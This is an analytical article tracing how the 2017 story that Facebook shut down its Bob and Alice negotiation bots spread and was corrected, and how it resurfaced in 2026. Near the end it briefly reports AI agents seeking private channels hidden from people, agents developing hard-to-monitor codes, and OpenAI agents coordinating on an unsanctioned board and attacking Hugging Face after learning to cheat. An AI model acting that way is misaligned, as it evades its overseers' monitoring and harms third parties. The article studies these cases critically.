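Dhruv Batra, one of the FAIR paper's five authors, replied to the coverage at its height in a Facebook post. Sneha dates the post to Monday 31 July 2017. Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), a story from the news agency IANS, dates it to late Tuesday and quotes much of it.

Batra wrote that the idea of AI agents inventing a language might alarm people outside the field, but that researchers had been publishing on it for decades. Agents often find unintuitive ways to get a high reward. Batra objected mainly to the talk of a shutdown. Changing the parameters of an experiment was "NOT the same as 'unplugging' or 'shutting down AI'", and if it were, every AI researcher would be shutting down AI "every time they kill a job on a machine", meaning every time they end a running program.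 Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" but named no article, from Digital Journal or anywhere else, for fear of setting off another round of quotes taken out of context.

IANS reported the complaint but presented the shutdown as fact in its first sentence, then repeated that Facebook had to act "because things got out of hand". It credited that phrase to "media reports" without mentioning that IANS itself had supplied it to much of the Indian press a few days earlier.

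Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, gave Snopes a fuller account. Like Batra in Co.Design, Lewis attributed the drift to a reward that ignored English. Lewis accepted that the bots had a simple language "in some sense", but called this neither important nor particularly surprising. In later experiments, the team used established techniques to "reward" correct English. "Reward" is a loose term here, because the paper describes keeping the partner bot fixed and adding more training to imitate human dialogue, not giving points for grammar. Lewis also said, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team had found that some bots weren't using English as people do, "so we stopped those experiments" and used other techniques to get the behaviour it wanted.

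Snopes also attributes to Lewis the passage about parameters and shutting down AI that IANS quotes from Batra's post. The two versions are almost identical, except that researchers "stop a job" in one and "kill a job" in the other. Lewis may have borrowed the passage, Facebook may have prepared an answer for both researchers, or Snopes may have merged two sources. It is safest to credit the argument to Batra, who posted it publicly, and not to count it as two independent statements.

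Snopes asked Lewis whether letting AI systems develop their own languages was inherently dangerous. Lewis said no, because such systems are "always trying to achieve the goals that were given to them". This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the bots lost their English by pursuing a goal that didn't require them to keep it. That omission wasted some of FAIR's training runs, but a similar one could do much more harm in a system that does something important.

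In the trade publication eWeek, Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, quotes a Facebook spokesperson as saying that the team put an end to the private language because it was outside the purpose of the study and was interfering with it. This explanation, like Co.Design's article, describes the end of a behaviour. Rash then paraphrases the spokesperson as stressing that the process Facebook shut down was experimental and not production software, so "shut down" could be the spokesperson's phrase or Rash's.

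Two days later Sneha called Facebook "tight-lipped" and wrote that it had issued no statement. The company seems to have answered reporters one at a time without publishing a denial, so outlets that were copying each other had no official text to use.

### What the researchers stopped

The best defence of Digital Journal's headline is in Lewis's answers. Lewis confirmed that the researchers stopped some experiments because of the bots' language. In its original summary line, Digital Journal wrote that researchers switched the system off when they realised it no longer used English, which is fairly close to what Lewis confirmed.

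Mark Wilson, who wrote the Co.Design article, offered a little more support, telling Sneha that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots to speak English. Asked whether that meant shutting them down for a moment, Wilson said "I mean, probably?" and commented that "literalism is difficult" on this point. Wilson was guessing, so Lewis is the better witness, but the guess is sensible because researchers who want to change how a model trains normally end the current run and start another.

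The researchers ended some runs, but Facebook did not close the project. Besides the company's word, the evidence is that the published results came from runs with the new training recipe and that a follow-up paper on negotiation appeared in December 2017.

The story that Facebook acted out of fear is also false, on all the available evidence. Batra, Lewis and the spokesperson denied a panic, but they had an obvious interest in doing so, and their denials alone would not settle the question. However, none of the alarmist articles quoted anyone at Facebook who described being afraid. FAIR had also announced the drift in June as a detail of its training method, which it probably would not have done if it had considered the drift an emergency.

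The headline can be defended only if "shut down AI" means "ended a training run". Digital Journal left out that the researchers then adjusted the system and continued their work, so most readers would assume that the project was over.

### Corrections with mistakes of their own

Corrections appeared almost as soon as the worst headlines did. McKay published one on Gizmodo on 31 July. The Register and the BBC followed on 1 August, and Sneha's reconstruction for BOOM came out on 3 August. *The 'creepy Facebook AI' story that captivated the media* (2017), published by the Ghanaian radio station Citi 97.3 FM, is a reprint of the BBC article, which The Drum credits to the technology reporter Chris Baraniuk.

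The corrections agreed that nobody at Facebook had panicked, but not on whether Facebook had shut anything down.

| Correction | Did Facebook shut anything down? | Mistake or simplification |
|---|---|---|
| McKay, Gizmodo | Yes, "the conversation" | Repeats Co.Design's mistaken term "generative adversarial network" |
| BBC, reprinted by Citi 97.3 FM | Yes, the system | Claims that the bots were programmed to experiment with language |
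| The Register | No | Blames a software bug |
| Snopes | Not the project, though Lewis's team stopped some experiments | Calls the bots' new words "easily decipherable" |
| Sneha, BOOM | No, it reprogrammed the bots | Repeats Co.Design's idea of a programming mistake |

The Register gave the firmest denial, writing that "no AI was shut down or killed" and that researchers had found and fixed a bug. The idea of a bug may come from Wilson, who wrote that the researchers had made "a mistake in programming". But a bug normally makes software behave differently from how its programmers designed it, and this training code worked as FAIR had designed it. The problem was FAIR's choice of what to reward and which bots to update. The Register also wrote that the fix let the researchers decipher their own results, but Lewis said they made the change because they wanted bots that could talk to people.

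The BBC's error could mislead readers more. The BBC wrote that the programming "crucially" had the bots experiment with language to see how this affected their dominance in the discussion. FAIR gave them no such instruction, and the odd wording was a side effect. A reader of the BBC's version might wonder why the team lost interest in what it had set out to study.

Several corrections also dropped the alarm but still portrayed the bots as clever. McKay wrote that the conversation is understandable once someone explains the bots' shorthand, but nobody had explained that particular exchange. Rash wrote that the bots "received points for efficiency", but their points came from the items they won.

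The BBC seems to have reconsidered this. In the reprint dated 1 August, it wrote that the bots had modified human language "for the purposes of more efficient interaction". The wording that The Drum quoted a day later fits the evidence better. There, the bots were trying to modify it for "more successful interactions", and "whether their approach worked or not was another matter".

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University, told The Register that the bots were "no more sentient than a bowl of noodles". Lipton partly blamed large corporate laboratories, saying they promoted their breakthroughs in a way most natural scientists would once have found unbecoming. Their blogs had "the look and feel of journalism" but made little or no effort to be objective. The Register added that technology companies often used words like "imagination" and "reasoning"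 to describe their software, and that Facebook had recently advertised for an editor to run campaigns about its progress in AI.

Lipton's criticism fits this case fairly well. The claim that the bots had "developed their own language" came from Facebook's June announcement, which also said, in a passage McKay quotes, that the bots could "think intelligently about what to say". This publicity made the bots sound more like people, but the announcement also explained why the researchers kept one bot fixed. The press, not Facebook, added the claim that engineers had panicked.

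### The Independent's revision

Copies of The Independent's article from before and after its correction show how much the correction changed. The version that Kirkpatrick posted on Robohub on 31 July began, "Facebook has shut down two artificial intelligences". A longer copy on the Ugandan news site Business Focus, titled *Facebook's Artificial Robots Shutdown After They Start Talking to Each Other*, has the same opening and no explanation of why the chats ended, though the site may have trimmed the text.

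The Independent later changed its opening to "Facebook abandoned an experiment". The revised article quotes Lewis's remark to Co.Design about wanting bots that could talk to people, and adds in brackets that the researchers had not acted out of fear or panic, "as has been suggested elsewhere". In a note at the end, the newspaper says it amended the article to stress this. A copy on the site Osho News (Griffin, 2017, *FB shuts down AI robots after they start talking to each other*) has the revised text and the note under the date 1 August, so the newspaper probably made the change within a day or so.

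The revision corrects the account of the researchers' motive but is weaker on the shutdown. The word "abandoned" still suggests that they gave up, when they changed the method and carried on. The article still describes the bots' wording as a language "they each understood". The headline still uses "shut down" for what happened to the robots, so anyone who reads only the headline sees no correction. Below it, the current page has a caption about Stephen Hawking's "terrifying warning" on AI.

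Some people who evidently saw the correction weren't reassured. Osho News printed the whole revised article, including the correction note, under its own headline that Facebook "shuts down AI robots". It added a comment that these creations seemed to be evolving to be more human-like "than we might want them to", and asked who was keeping an eye on them.

KAUST (2017), a page from a Saudi science university dated 24 October, shows the same thing happening nearly three months later. Introducing an interview with a professor of computer science, it reports that the Facebook team "decided to switch them off" because humans couldn't understand the two machines. Soon afterwards it quotes Batra's complaint that reporters were "clickbaity and irresponsible", but it omits his point about what had actually stopped.

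### How the story came back

In July 2021, USA Today fact-checked a Facebook post that repeated the claim. The claim returned to the news in early 2026 because of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people can only watch. Some agents there appeared to discuss setting up encrypted channels hidden from people, and several outlets took this as a sign that machines were conspiring.

Kahn (2026) interviewed Batra for Fortune in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*. "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out over and over again", Batra said. He said people kept finding intention and agency in things that had "perfectly reasonable mechanistic explanations", and he thought this tendency revealed more about people than about bots.

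Kahn correctly reported that Facebook had adjusted the experiment and continued the research. But Kahn also presented the bots' gibberish as an efficient code and translated one of Bob's lines as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", which is only a guess. The claim that the bots were using a code has lasted better than the shutdown claim, perhaps because few of the corrections challenged it.

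The two episodes also differ in how the odd behaviour arose. Facebook's bots were still in training, so their wording changed with every deal they won or lost. The Moltbook agents ran on language models that had finished training, and their internal connections did not change as they posted. Kahn argued that an agent asking for a private channel was probably producing what a bot would plausibly write on a site like Moltbook. Its training data included science fiction about scheming machines and many human requests to continue a chat in private. Batra pointed out that the data must also have included coverage of the 2017 experiment, and said "we're hearing an echo of an echo of an echo". If Batra is right, the false reports about Bob and Alice may have helped to produce the Moltbook scare.

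Some of the Moltbook material may not have come from agents. Of the three most viral screenshots about private communication, a researcher traced two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Batra did see a real danger in the software behind the agents, which could act on users' computers, and called it "a security nightmare".

Kahn ended with a warning about reinforcement learning. It played a fairly small part in training language models, Kahn wrote, but some researchers wanted to use it far more, including in agents that would keep learning as they worked. If such agents had to cooperate, Kahn warned, they might well develop private codes that people would struggle to read and monitor. Kahn cited OpenAI experiments in which agents invented signals to coordinate a task. The warning is reasonable, and if anything it came late, because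 developers were already using reinforcement learning heavily for models that reason before they answer, and some of those models had drifted from readable text.

Seven months later, Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) reported a study by the start-up Emergence in which agents running on Claude, Gemini, Grok and other models developed shorthand and new meanings for words. Up to half of their messages were incomprehensible to people. If the models were finished ones, as their names suggest, agents can develop a private code without further training. Each message becomes part of what the next agent reads, so new usage can spread through a group without any change to the models. That would make Kahn's distinction less reassuring than it first appears. "Secret" is still the wrong word, since shorthand can baffle outsiders without any intention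 to hide.

Two other articles that September returned to Bob and Alice directly. One was *Bob y Alice* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!. Its headline says it tells the true story of the two AIs that Meta "switched off" for speaking in their own code, and why they now endanger humanity. The site itself put "switched off" in quotation marks. Its summary describes a case in which AI did nothing extraordinary, which is hard to reconcile with the headline's claim of danger to humanity.

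In *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice*, an opinion article in the New Indian Express, Tewari (2026) correctly explains that the bots drifted away from English because nobody rewarded them for using it, but then states that Facebook "had to shut down the duo". Tewari compares the bots with the OpenAI agents that coordinated on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, about 700 of which went on to attack the AI platform Hugging Face, and calls the later case "Bob and Alice, at industrial scale". According to Tewari, OpenAI concluded that it had accidentally trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other.

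The comparison is fair as a point about training, because in both cases the reward encouraged behavior the developers didn't want. The consequences were very different, since OpenAI's agents broke into real servers and Facebook's bots only mishandled a conversation about hats and balls. Tewari's argument also doesn't depend on a shutdown. FAIR noticed the drift, found its cause and changed the training before publishing, which is a better example for today's laboratories than a shutdown would have been.
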